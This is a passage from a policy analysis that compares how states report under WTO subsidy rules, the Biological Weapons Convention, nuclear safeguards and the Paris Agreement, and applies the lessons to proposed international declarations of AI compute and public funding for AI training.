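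Tying exemptions to reporting would reward governments that report, which the SCM Agreement has not done since its protected category of subsidies lapsed. A government that failed to report would lose its exemption without anyone having to vote to punish it. The condition would work best on developing countries with large fleets, which have the most to lose from the new bans. It would do little where a government expects no challenge to its subsidies, and unless someone checked the reports, one with little detail might be enough to keep the exemption.

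Under Article 12, the Fisheries Agreement ends on 15 September 2029 unless members have adopted comprehensive rules by then or the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The Trade β Blog describes the current talks as brainstorming, with actual negotiations due to resume in 2027. If the talks fail and the Agreement lapses, large fishing members will have had to report the extra subsidy details only twice, in June 2027 and June 2029, and members allowed to report every four years perhaps only once.

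## State declarations under arms control and climate treaties

Governments also report on themselves under arms control and climate treaties. If they report just as badly there, the WTO's record may only reflect how hard it is to get any state to report. If they report better, something about subsidies or the WTO is probably holding reporting back. Three of these systems differ from the WTO's, and from one another, in who checks the reports: nobody verifies the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, inspectors check nuclear declarations, and expert reviewers examine climate reports.

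### Biological weapons: reports nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as confidence-building measures. Each report is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. The six forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A government can mark any form "nothing to declare", much like a nil notification.

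The duty to report under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is weaker than the WTO's because it is not in the treaty. A government that sends nothing faces no penalty. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, and found that governments still disagree about whether they must report or are only encouraged to.

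A larger share of governments nevertheless file reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) than submit subsidy notifications to the WTO. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives a record 113 BWC reports for 2024, from about 60% of the members at the time. By 12 September 2025, five months after that year's deadline, 108 of 189 members (57%) had reported, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The WTO's rate for the 2025 cycle was only 44% after sixteen months.

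Reporting under the convention is also rising, the opposite of the WTO's trend. Until 2021, no more than half the members had reported in any year. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) transcribes a briefing by Daniel Feakes, head of the convention's support unit, who said that the number of members reporting on time rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, and the number that had never reported fell from 62 to 35. The 2020 figure may be unusually low because the deadline came in the first weeks of the pandemic, but CBW Events describes a rise every year since 2017.

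Feakes credits the increase to outreach and growing interest among members. Since 2022 his unit, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, has held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. Voluntary donations fund most of this, and he warned that the gains could be reversed if they stopped. The unit also makes it easy to start reporting. Its guidance *How to submit* calls a late report "much better than failing to make a submission at all", and governments can begin with a single form and add others in later years. A report with one form counts as filed, so part of the increase may consist of very short reports.

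Three Gulf states, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, have sent the WTO no subsidy notification for years, yet all three reported under the Biological Weapons Convention in at least three of the five years to 2025. Different ministries handle the two subjects, but the governments may also see more to gain from reporting on biology, since silence about laboratories can raise suspicions of a weapons programme.

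A good filing record does not prove that the reports are true. In August 2025 Russia told the other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention that it had taken part in the yearly exchange of reports every year since it began in 1987. In the first of those years, the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Western governments had learned of it largely from defectors, not from the reports.

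The experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues worried about omissions and errors, deliberate or not. They thought governments were unlikely to disclose anything incriminating, or anything not already available elsewhere. Some gaps have innocent causes, such as different ideas of what counts as biodefence, but without a formal review nobody can establish why a particular gap exists. Most of the delegations interviewed represented countries that report regularly, so the study provides less evidence about why others send nothing.

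At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 officials who handle the convention in their own countries. Of these, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% did so regularly. Members can read every report, but governments had restricted 65% of the 2025 reports to other members, so outside researchers could see only about a third.

Compiling a report is difficult for reasons that also apply to subsidy notification. Many of the responsible officials have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, and some lack staff or time. In the same poll, a third of the officials said they spent more than two weeks on the task. The first report takes the most work, because in later years officials can update the previous one.

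### Nuclear safeguards: North Korea's first report

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They file an initial report, then updates on changes and the results of regular stocktakes. IAEA inspectors compare these reports with each plant's records, measure and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. Under a similar system in the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare weapons and certain chemical plants to a separate inspectorate.

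A submission rate would be less informative for nuclear material reports than for subsidy notifications. Reporting dates depend on each plant's activity, and many states have so little material that they owe few reports. Inspectors who visit a plant will also notice if its reports have stopped.

North Korea is the best-known case in which inspectors found an initial declaration to be false. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but the agreement took effect only in 1992. A government could therefore delay its first declaration for years, even under a treaty that provided for inspections.

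In its initial report, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment to test this. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in each sample indicated when North Korea had separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several separations over a number of years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said came from the same work.

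American satellite pictures showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board then reported North Korea to the United Nations Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions then. The inspectors had proved that the declaration was wrong, but they never established how much plutonium was missing from it.

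Checking declared items does not reveal undeclared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked the material Iraq had declared, while the government ran a secret weapons programme at other sites and in buildings the inspectors did not visit. Similarly, the researchers who traced 99% of the money in China's subsidy reports to original documents could not use that check to find subsidies missing from the reports. After the Gulf War, IAEA members agreed on an additional protocol that requires wider declarations and gives inspectors access to more places, but each state decides whether to accept it.

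Inspectorates keep the information governments give them confidential. In OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy head of the chemical weapons inspectorate linked its strict confidentiality rules to how intrusive its inspections are. A government may reveal more to staff who must keep the information secret than to its rivals. Confidential subsidy reports would reduce the fear of legal challenge, but exporters and their governments could not use them.

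Nuclear material is also easier to account for than subsidies, some of which, such as tax credits, leave no physical trace. Plant operators measure the material for their own purposes, usually at a small number of known sites. Outsiders can photograph a reactor from space, although they need samples to test a claim about plutonium.

### The Paris Agreement: reports that experts review

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires governments to report every two years on their greenhouse gas emissions and progress towards their own climate targets. Rich countries must also report the support they give to poorer ones. The first of these biennial transparency reports was due on 31 December 2024. The least-developed countries and small island developing states may report at their discretion, according to the UN climate secretariat's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

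Two months after the deadline for the first biennial transparency reports, 105 parties had submitted theirs and 90 had not, according to Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) lists 140 submissions by mid-November 2026, or 72% of the 194 parties. The WTO's 2019 cycle had a submission rate of 51% after about the same length of time. Both percentages count the European Union and its member states separately. The figure of 140 comes from a draft decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the talks failed to agree on a "pact", but that does not affect the number of reports received.

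Parties to the Paris Agreement that are required to report do so at a much higher rate than those with discretion. By July 2026, 105 parties had met the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not, a compliance rate of 88%, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Of the remaining 75 or so parties, which have discretion, 27 (36%) had reported by early June, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). The obligation may explain part of the difference, but the countries with discretion are also the poorest and smallest.

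When a party misses a mandatory report, a compliance committee that describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" opens a case, writes to the government and offers consultations. In 2025 it opened 208 cases, most of them about late climate targets. At the start of October 2025, about 28 parties had still not submitted a mandatory report. Thirteen of them submitted one by the committee's meeting in March 2026, but only one more did so by July.

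Over the same winter, nine of the nearly 60 parties with discretion that had not yet reported also submitted reports. About 46% of the parties in breach reported, compared with 16% of those with discretion, which could not be in breach. The letters probably helped, although the parties in breach were generally richer and may already have been closer to finishing their reports. WTO staff also send reminders, but no WTO committee opens a case about each missing subsidy report.

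Teams of experts then check whether each report follows the agreed rules and recommend improvements for the next one. They had completed 112 reviews by November 2026. The UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) gives guidance on problems reviewers have encountered. Some governments leave out required tables. Many of those whose targets depend on conditions, such as foreign aid, do not say what the conditions are. Reviewers may ask for an explanation, but the government itself decides whether its conditions have been met.

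The compliance committee can also consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report, but it is still working out criteria for them. Until it finishes, a party that ignores the reviewers' advice faces few consequences other than repeated advice.

A similar review of subsidy notifications would catch missing amounts and skipped questions, and perhaps obvious errors, such as when Germany confused a million with a billion. But to find an omitted programme, reviewers would have to research the member's subsidies independently, as they would for a shadow notification.

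Climate reports are at least as hard to compile as subsidy reports. According to the UNFCCC, many governments needed a great deal of time, money and staff to prepare their first report, and many developing countries relied on foreign consultants or a small group of trained officials. Some also struggled with English-language forms and software. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helps developing countries pay for the work, though many complained that the money was insufficient or came late. The WTO offers training for ordinary subsidy reports, but its only comparable fund is for fisheries.

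Outsiders can check parts of a country's emissions report without the government's help. Researchers estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel statistics, and satellites can detect large methane leaks. Estimates of emissions from forests and soils are much less certain, so a discrepancy there may come from the estimation method rather than a false report.

### Subsidy notification beside the other systems

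The table gives the latest counts for the WTO's 2025 cycle, the biological weapons reports due in April 2025 and the first climate reports.

| | Subsidies | Biological weapons | Nuclear material | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Binding | Not in the treaty | Binding | Binding, with discretion for the poorest countries and small islands |
| Share filed | 44% after 16 months | 57% after 5 months | No comparable rate | 72% after 23 months |
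| Who checks | Other members, through questions | Nobody | Inspectors | Expert reviewers |
| Cost of a missing report | Reminders and criticism in committee | None | Possible referral to the Security Council | Letters and consultations |
| Who can read it | Everyone | All members; the public sees about a third | Mainly the inspectorate | Everyone |
| Difficulty of compiling | High: many ministries and provinces | Moderate: several ministries and laboratories | Moderate: measured stocks at known sites | High: emissions data, projections and policies |
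| Outside measurement | Possible where budgets are public | Publications and outbreaks, but little laboratory work | Satellite pictures; samples need access | Good for fuel use, poor for forests |

The WTO has the lowest filing rate in the table, and another arms treaty, the Arms Trade Treaty, also does better. It requires governments to report their weapons imports and exports by 31 May each year. By late August 2026, 61% of the 115 governments that owed a report for 2025 had sent one, according to Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*. The WTO's weak filing record is therefore not universal, though a large minority of states fails to report under the other treaties too.

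Governments more typically file incomplete or false reports than none at all. Germany, the Soviet Union and North Korea all filed reports, but Germany omitted most of its subsidies, the Soviet Union concealed a weapons programme and North Korea misstated how much plutonium it had. These cases differ greatly in seriousness.

### How far the comparison goes

Better filing cannot be credited to inspection, because the nuclear system has no filing rate to compare with the others. Even if it had a better rate, differences in membership and stakes could explain it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas every WTO member must report its subsidies, including those least willing to. A suspicious nuclear declaration can lead to a security crisis, so other governments use intelligence agencies to check it, which few would do for a subsidy such as a shipyard grant.

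The four systems differ in at least seven ways, so they are too few to show which difference matters. Expert reviews, the committee's letters, funding for compiling the reports and public interest in the subject could each explain why the rate is higher for climate reports than for subsidy reports.

Even these few cases can disprove general claims. A binding duty is not enough to produce good filing, since governments file more biological weapons reports without one. Filing can also improve without penalties, as it has under the Biological Weapons Convention. Publishing every report does not stop governments from filing either. If it did, the filing rate for climate reports, which are all published, would be much lower.

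Following one system through a change in its rules would give better evidence, because the members and the subject stay the same. The Biological Weapons Convention may provide such a case. Its members have been negotiating recommendations that include regular training and a review of the forms, and Switzerland wants the support unit to analyse what the reports contain. By August 2026 the members had provisionally agreed on about 90% of the text (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). But they decide by consensus, and Russian objections ended their annual meeting in December 2025 on its first day (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). The last scheduled round of talks begins on 7 December 2026.

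The second climate treaty reports, due on 31 December 2026, will be an earlier test of whether states keep filing at the same rate. The WTO's filing rate dropped sharply after its first cycle.

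## What the record implies for state reports on AI compute and training support

No treaty yet requires governments to tell one another how much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) they have. But WTO members must report some of the public money that pays for it, above all subsidies for chip factories. The United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea all submit subsidy reports and spend heavily on chips, so their reports are the closest evidence of how states would declare their support for AI.

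### Chip subsidies since 2022

By January 2025, Global Trade Alert had counted 567 semiconductor subsidy measures in 44 jurisdictions since 2017. In *Chip Security*, Kim (2025) puts the worldwide subsidy race that followed the American CHIPS and Science Act at $380 billion. The table lists some large or recent measures and the first full report that should include each one, because a report covers the years just completed.

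| Member | Measure | Date | First full report | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS Act: $39 billion for manufacturing, plus a 25% tax credit | August 2022 | 2023 | Global Trade Alert |
| EU | Chips Act: a planned €43 billion of public and private money | 2023 | 2025 | OECD |
| Japan | $4.86 billion for a second plant run by a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC | February 2024 | 2025 | Global Trade Alert |
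| South Korea | Support package of 26 trillion won | May 2024 | 2025 | Global Trade Alert |
| China | Third national chip fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | May 2024 | 2025 | Global Trade Alert |
| United States | $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel | August 2025 | 2027 | Global Trade Alert |
| United States | $500 million for SandboxAQ's AI platform for finding chip materials | June 2026 | 2027 | Global Trade Alert |

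All five members had submitted their 2023 reports by October 2024, when the WTO listed the reports for review, but those reports came too early to cover most of these measures. The purchase of Intel shares does not have to appear in a full report until 30 June 2027, 22 months after Intel announced it.

No one seems to have published a count of the programmes for chips, data centres or AI computing in the five members' reports. Such a count would be hard to compile because the form has no code for the industry and a grant to a chip plant may come under a general regional scheme.

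The WTO Secretariat reported on China in 2024 as part of the country's periodic trade policy review, one of the few occasions on which WTO staff publish their own account of a member's policies. According to XM's *China's industrial support programmes lack transparency, WTO says*, the Secretariat could not work out the size of the state funds that buy shares in key industries, including semiconductors, and wrote that the funds' incentives "have generally not been notified to the WTO".

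China could answer that a fund which invests on market terms gives no benefit, so there is no subsidy to report. The OECD tested this kind of claim in a 2019 study of 21 firms that together earned about two thirds of the world's chip revenue. Governments had published too little, so the OECD worked from company accounts. According to a summary by the Office of the United States Trade Representative and the U.S. Department of Commerce, the study found that six firms with state investment received $5 billion to $15 billion through equity on which the state accepted below-market returns. China supplied 86% of that support. The upper estimate is three times the lower one, so even with company accounts the OECD could not value the support precisely.

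The United States now faces the same difficulty. The price it paid for its stake in Intel values the whole company at about $90 billion, and whether the purchase was a subsidy depends on what a private investor would have paid that day. If American officials consider the price fair, they can leave the purchase out of the 2027 report and still claim to have followed the rules.

Other governments also support chipmakers in forms that are hard to classify. Global Trade Alert describes 2.5 trillion of South Korea's 26 trillion won as state aid. According to RAND, an American research organisation, China's direct subsidies and tax breaks have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, and the state increasingly uses investment funds, targeted credit and purchasing mandates. Officials can list a grant easily, but for an investment or a loan they must first judge what terms the market would have offered.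 Reports on chip support may therefore become less complete even if officials are no more secretive than before.

### What other members asked

The October 2024 agenda lists who sent written questions about the five members' 2023 reports, but not what they asked. Australia questioned all five. The United Kingdom questioned China and the United States, while Canada and the United States questioned only China. China, the EU, Japan and South Korea asked nothing about one another's reports or the United States' report.

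China raised its objections to American chip subsidies in the meetings instead. *China criticizes US violation of WTO's non-discrimination principle* (Kanth, 2025) reports that in April 2025 China objected to a clause of the CHIPS Act that bars recipients from building or expanding advanced factories in certain countries for ten years. China also cited an award of $7.86 billion to a single American company in November 2024. The United States replied that it would not apologise for protecting its supply chains. The dispute was about whether the subsidies were fair, and China already knew the size of the award.

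The United States has asked China for missing information, including about programmes absent from China's report. USTR and the Commerce Department say that China is the only member that refuses to answer any questions about unreported programmes. The United States proposed a rule requiring members to answer, and seven other members co-sponsored it, including the EU and Japan. China and Russia objected that it would create new obligations.

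The United States can still ask about such programmes under Article 25.8, but there is no deadline for the answer. Even a deadline may not produce one. China had 45 days to answer the 2020 US request for documents on chips and fishing, but in January 2025 the United States was still waiting for a proper written response.

A government has now also lost a dispute over subsidies it had reported. The United States included several clean-energy tax credits in its notification of 10 November 2023. China opened a dispute about the credits in March 2024, and USTR says a panel found in January 2026 that they were prohibited subsidies. The notification probably wasn't what revealed the credits, since they were in a published American law. But the case shows officials that reporting a subsidy does not protect it from a legal challenge.

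Fear of a complaint can also affect the subsidy itself. In April 2024, South Korean chipmakers wanted direct grants like those in the United States and Japan. The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Subsidies Blocked by 'WTO Risk'* reported that the government was holding back because it feared WTO litigation.

Governments can also act on what they learn without going to the WTO. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) imposes a tariff on Chinese semiconductors under US law because of China's policies to dominate the industry. The tariff starts at zero and rises on 23 June 2027, a week before China's next subsidy report is due.

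### Free computing and the gap for services

The SCM Agreement is one of the WTO's agreements on trade in goods. A chip is a good, so the agreement clearly covers a grant to a chip factory. An AI developer usually sells access to a model over the internet, which is a service, so free cloud computing for that developer may fall outside the duty to report.

The WTO's agreement on services requires members to negotiate rules on subsidies and to exchange information for that purpose. The negotiations have produced no rules, and members have no regular duty to report services subsidies comparable to the one in Article 25.

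Suppose Arvenia's digital ministry buys 30 million crowns' worth of cloud computing a year and gives it to users it selects. An AI company that sells chatbot subscriptions receives 20 million crowns' worth, a shipyard that simulates hull designs receives 8 million, and a university receives 2 million. Free computing is a financial contribution with an obvious benefit, and the ministry's choice of users makes it specific. But only the shipyard makes goods, so Arvenia could report 8 million of the 30 million crowns (27%) and reasonably argue that its report was complete, even though two thirds of the computing went to the AI company.

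Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption is probably a subsidy to a service supplier, because the operator sells computing. But if a state granted it only for servers made in the United States, it would favour domestic goods over imports, which the SCM Agreement prohibits.

Some programmes are hard to classify as support for goods or for services. The European Union's *Actions under the Chips for Europe Initiative 2.0* describes a cloud-based platform with tools and libraries for designing chips. The platform is a service, but a company that uses it to design chips and then sells them is a producer of goods, so the help it receives could be reportable. A company that only licenses its designs is harder to classify, as is SandboxAQ, whose AI platform might lead to a new material or only to data about one.

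An AI agreement could avoid these distinctions by basing reports on what a government provides instead of what the recipient sells. Arvenia would then report all 30 million crowns. Reporting the number of chip-hours would be better, because the price of computing changes quickly.

### What proposed agreements would have states declare

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify an international agreement on AI. Most concern agreements that would limit or supervise very large training runs, the computations that produce new models. States or companies would declare their chips, data centres and training runs.

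In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a three-part system for checking developers' records of AI training. AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched those records. A register would track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that inspectors knew which chips existed.

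Inspectors can check declared chips by testing a fairly small random sample. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and a developer uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared run. If inspectors test 300 chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding the run (1 − 0.99^300). But if the country had left those 1,000 chips out of its declaration, inspectors could test every declared chip and still not find the run. The system therefore depends more on a complete declaration than on inspections.

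*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) relies less on declarations. It reviews ten methods of finding unauthorised training runs and data centres. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two use chips that reveal their location or report on their own activity.

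*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A violation that escapes one layer is meant to show up in another. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely more on declarations and people.

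Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, drafted a stricter treaty the same year. It would ban the largest training runs and move all but small groups of AI chips into facilities that governments declare and inspectors monitor. Declarations would matter most at the start, when each government would have to report where its chips were.

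None of these proposals makes public funding a main item. A duty to report public funding would be closer to the SCM Agreement, and the reports could reveal a state's plans before there was a building to photograph. The next table compares the four kinds of declaration.

| Declaration | Who has the records | Independent evidence | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Owners and cloud companies | Manufacturers' sales records, customs data | Resold chips and chips from domestic factories |
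| Data centres | Operators and electricity companies | Satellite images, power use, site visits | What the chips are computing |
| Large training runs | AI developers | Chip records, inspections, staff testimony | Runs at undeclared sites |
| Public funding | Ministries, agencies and state funds | Budgets and company accounts | Cheap credit, equity and secret contracts |

WTO reports give direct evidence about only one of the four, public funding. How far their lessons apply to the other three depends on how closely compute resembles subsidies.

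### A few large holders

The WTO's submission rate is low mainly because many small members submit no notifications. AI compute is concentrated in far fewer countries than the WTO has members. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its database and China about 15%. The database covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but these two countries clearly hold most of the world's AI compute.

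The finding that more than half of governments fail to report therefore matters much less for an AI agreement, which could work with very few declarations. Lack of staff would also rarely be an excuse, since a country that can buy hundreds of thousands of AI chips can pay officials to count them. A small country that hosts one large foreign-owned data centre might be an exception, because its ministry would depend on the owner for the numbers.

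Because compute is concentrated, a single refusal could also ruin the system. If Grenada sends no subsidy report, other members lose almost nothing, but a compute agreement without the United States or China would leave out much of what it was meant to cover. Either government could therefore demand weaker rules as a condition of joining.

A small group does not guarantee frankness either. China, Taiwan, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States already have a forum for semiconductor policy. *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (Wolff 2022) is an address to the forum's October 2022 meeting in Japan, and its full title refers to a period of "intensified official support". The subsidy race continued after the meeting, and China and the United States still argue about each other's chip subsidies in the SCM Committee.

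### Incomplete and late declarations

Germany's 2006 report contained about an eighth of its subsidies by value. In a compute agreement, omissions of that kind would matter much more than missing reports from small states. Some causes of omission would be weaker, because an official reporting chips would need a list of the models covered and a date for the count, rather than having to decide, as with subsidies, whether a measure confers a benefit and is specific.

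Governments would still disagree about which country should report a chip. A company from one country may own chips in a second country and rent them to a developer in a third. If each government reports only the chips its own developers use, the host country may report almost none of the chips on its territory. If all three report every chip connected with their country, the same chips are counted three times. An agreement could require the host country to report the chips and name the owner and main users, much as a coastal state reports foreign vessels under the Fisheries Agreement.

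Many WTO members also miss the reporting deadline. By the Committee's last meeting of 2025, a few months after the deadline, 113 members had not submitted their 2025 reports, according to the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). Such delays do less harm with subsidies than they would with AI compute and training support, because many subsidy programmes run for years with little change.

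Compute changes faster than subsidies do. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, an accurate count will cover only 35% of the stock 18 months later. A two-year cycle like the WTO's would be too slow for finding a new cluster. Governments would have to report large additions within weeks, as they report changes in nuclear material, but could report the full inventory once a year.

Undisclosed omissions like those in WTO subsidy notifications are easier to prevent. A form for reporting compute could require governments to enter a figure, even if it is zero, for each class of chip and each region, much as Steenblik and Simón proposed for subsidies.

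### What outsiders can see

The analogy with subsidies is weakest on outside evidence, because other governments can check compute more easily. Unlike a tax credit, a large data centre needs land, cooling equipment, a grid connection and usually a building permit. Other governments can photograph the site and estimate its power supply. They can also compare the number of chips a country declares with sales by the few companies that make advanced chips.

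These checks work best on large sites and on totals. A photograph does not show whether a data centre is training a model, running one for customers or forecasting the weather. Inspectors would still need records from the chips or the developer to check training runs.

### Records that belong to companies

A government can get most of the information for a subsidy report from its own offices, but it would need private companies to provide most of the information about compute. In Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' database, companies' share of computing performance grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A state can declare this compute only if its law requires the owners to report it.

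Such laws can be short-lived. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about very large computing clusters and training runs, but the next president revoked it in January 2025. If the United States had promised other countries declarations based on that order, it would have lost the source of its data within fifteen months. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations. Because it is legislation, that rule is harder to repeal, but it covers models and does not provide a count of chips.

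Companies would also object to publication. Competitors could use a list of training runs to work out when a new model was coming, and thieves and saboteurs could use a list of sites. The WTO publishes every subsidy report, so its record does not show how governments would behave if only inspectors could read their declarations. States already make confidential declarations to nuclear inspectors, and an AI agreement would probably have to keep details confidential too, while publishing national totals.

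### Military secrecy

Subsidies concern money and market share, while compute may also support weapons, intelligence work and cyberattacks. Governments would therefore have more reason to hide compute than to hide a shipyard grant, and rivals would have more reason to look for it, using intelligence agencies if necessary.

Article XXI of the 1947 GATT does not oblige a government to disclose information if the government considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. According to Kim, the American government justified the CHIPS Act as a national security law. Kanth reports that in April 2025 the United States invoked the WTO's security exception in the SCM Committee to defend its tariffs. Members disagree about how far such exceptions reach, but a government that already describes its chip programmes as a security matter could try to withhold the details on the same ground.

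A similar clause in an AI agreement could leave the most important compute out of the declarations. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, 100,000 of them in military data centres. If it may omit the military chips without saying so, readers will think the total is 900,000. If it must report their total number but not their locations, readers will at least know how many chips inspectors cannot visit. Arms control negotiators would recognise this compromise, but the number would be very hard to check.

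### Rewards for declaring

The United States' paper on reform attributes some members' missing subsidy reports to "a choice not to be transparent". It also quotes the EU's finding that the present rules contain "too few incentives to notify". The EU would like reported measures to have some advantage over unreported ones.

Parties to an AI agreement could offer a more valuable reward for reporting than WTO members can. Countries that make advanced chips could sell them freely to states that declare their stocks and restrict sales to states that do not. This would work best on countries that depend on imports. It would do less to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would have less effect on China each year as its own factories improve. These two countries hold the most chips, and each would need another reason to declare its stocks, most likely that the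 other had done so.

### Coverage in a worked example

The submission rate counts every state equally, so it would be a poor measure for compute. A better one is coverage, the share of the world's compute that appears in declarations:

Coverage = sum over all states of (share of compute) × (1 if the state filed, 0 if not) × (completeness)

In a hypothetical world of 44 states, State A has 60% of the compute, B has 20%, C has 8% and D has 4%. The other forty states have 0.2% each, or 8% together. If only A and B file, and each declares 90% of its compute, coverage is (0.60 × 1 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 1 × 0.90) = 0.72, or 72%. The next table compares this with other outcomes.

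| States that file | Completeness | Filing rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and all 40 small states | 100% | 95% | 20% |
| All 44 states | A and B 12%, the others 100% | 100% | 30% |
| A and B only | 90% | 5% | 72% |
| A, B, C, D and 15 small states | The large four 90%, the small ones 100% | 43% | 86% |

The last row has about the same filing rate as the WTO's 2025 cycle, yet its coverage is the highest in the table. In the second row every state files, but the two largest states' reports are only as complete as Germany's was in 2006, and 70% of the world's compute goes unreported. An official with a limited budget should therefore spend it on A's declaration. Raising the completeness of that declaration by ten percentage points increases coverage by six points, as much as if 30 small states began to file complete reports.

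The shares and completeness figures in the formula have to come from an independent estimate, for example from chipmakers' sales, because the declarations cannot supply them. If A has 60 units of compute and declares 30, while all the others declare their combined 40 units in full, the declared total is 70. Anyone who mistook that for the world total would conclude that coverage was 100%, when it was really 70%.

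High coverage can also leave a dangerous number of chips undeclared. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, A hides a tenth of its stock, and every other state declares everything. Coverage is 94%, but A has 600,000 hidden chips, more than D's entire stock. If a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips, A could carry out six at once. Governments could accept 94% coverage in an agreement meant to inform them about trends. If the agreement is meant to prevent any forbidden run, they could not rely on that figure and would need a separate estimate of the largest cluster that might have gone undetected.

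Coverage also falls over time. If the number of chips doubles every year and nobody updates the declarations, the 86% in the last row drops to 43% after one year and 30% after 18 months.

### A baseline or a false comfort

Declarations are useful even when nobody trusts them, because they commit a government to a statement that others can test. Inspectors could expose North Korea's false nuclear report only because it had declared a specific amount of plutonium. A list of data centres would work similarly. If a satellite photographed a large site that was not on the list, another government could ask why it was missing. Without the list, the site would not stand out from other buildings. Declarations also give inspectors a starting point and make governments set up a way to collect the information, as China eventually did for local subsidies.

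WTO experience suggests that state reports on AI compute and training support will work only if governments must answer questions about things they have not declared, and must do so by a fixed deadline. China refuses to answer such questions when other members review its subsidy reports. A state that could decline to discuss an undeclared data centre, or take five years to answer questions about it, would lose little by leaving it out of its report.

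The argument against declarations is that they can make governments feel safer than they are. The Soviet Union and Iraq both made declarations while running secret weapons programmes. A false list of data centres could keep inspectors busy at the declared sites. Honest states would also have given their rivals an accurate account of their own compute in exchange for a false one.

This danger is greatest when success is publicly measured by the number of reports filed. Ministers who hear that every state has filed may not ask how much each one left out, and intelligence agencies may move their analysts to other work. The danger is smaller if everyone treats the reports as unverified claims. Governments that already suspect each other over AI may well do this, but the officials who negotiated the agreement will be tempted to present a full set of reports as proof that it works.

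An agreement's staff could limit the problem by publishing both the compute that states have declared and the part of it confirmed through inspections or sales records. If only A and B had filed and inspectors had confirmed half of what each declared, the first figure would be 72% and the second 36%.
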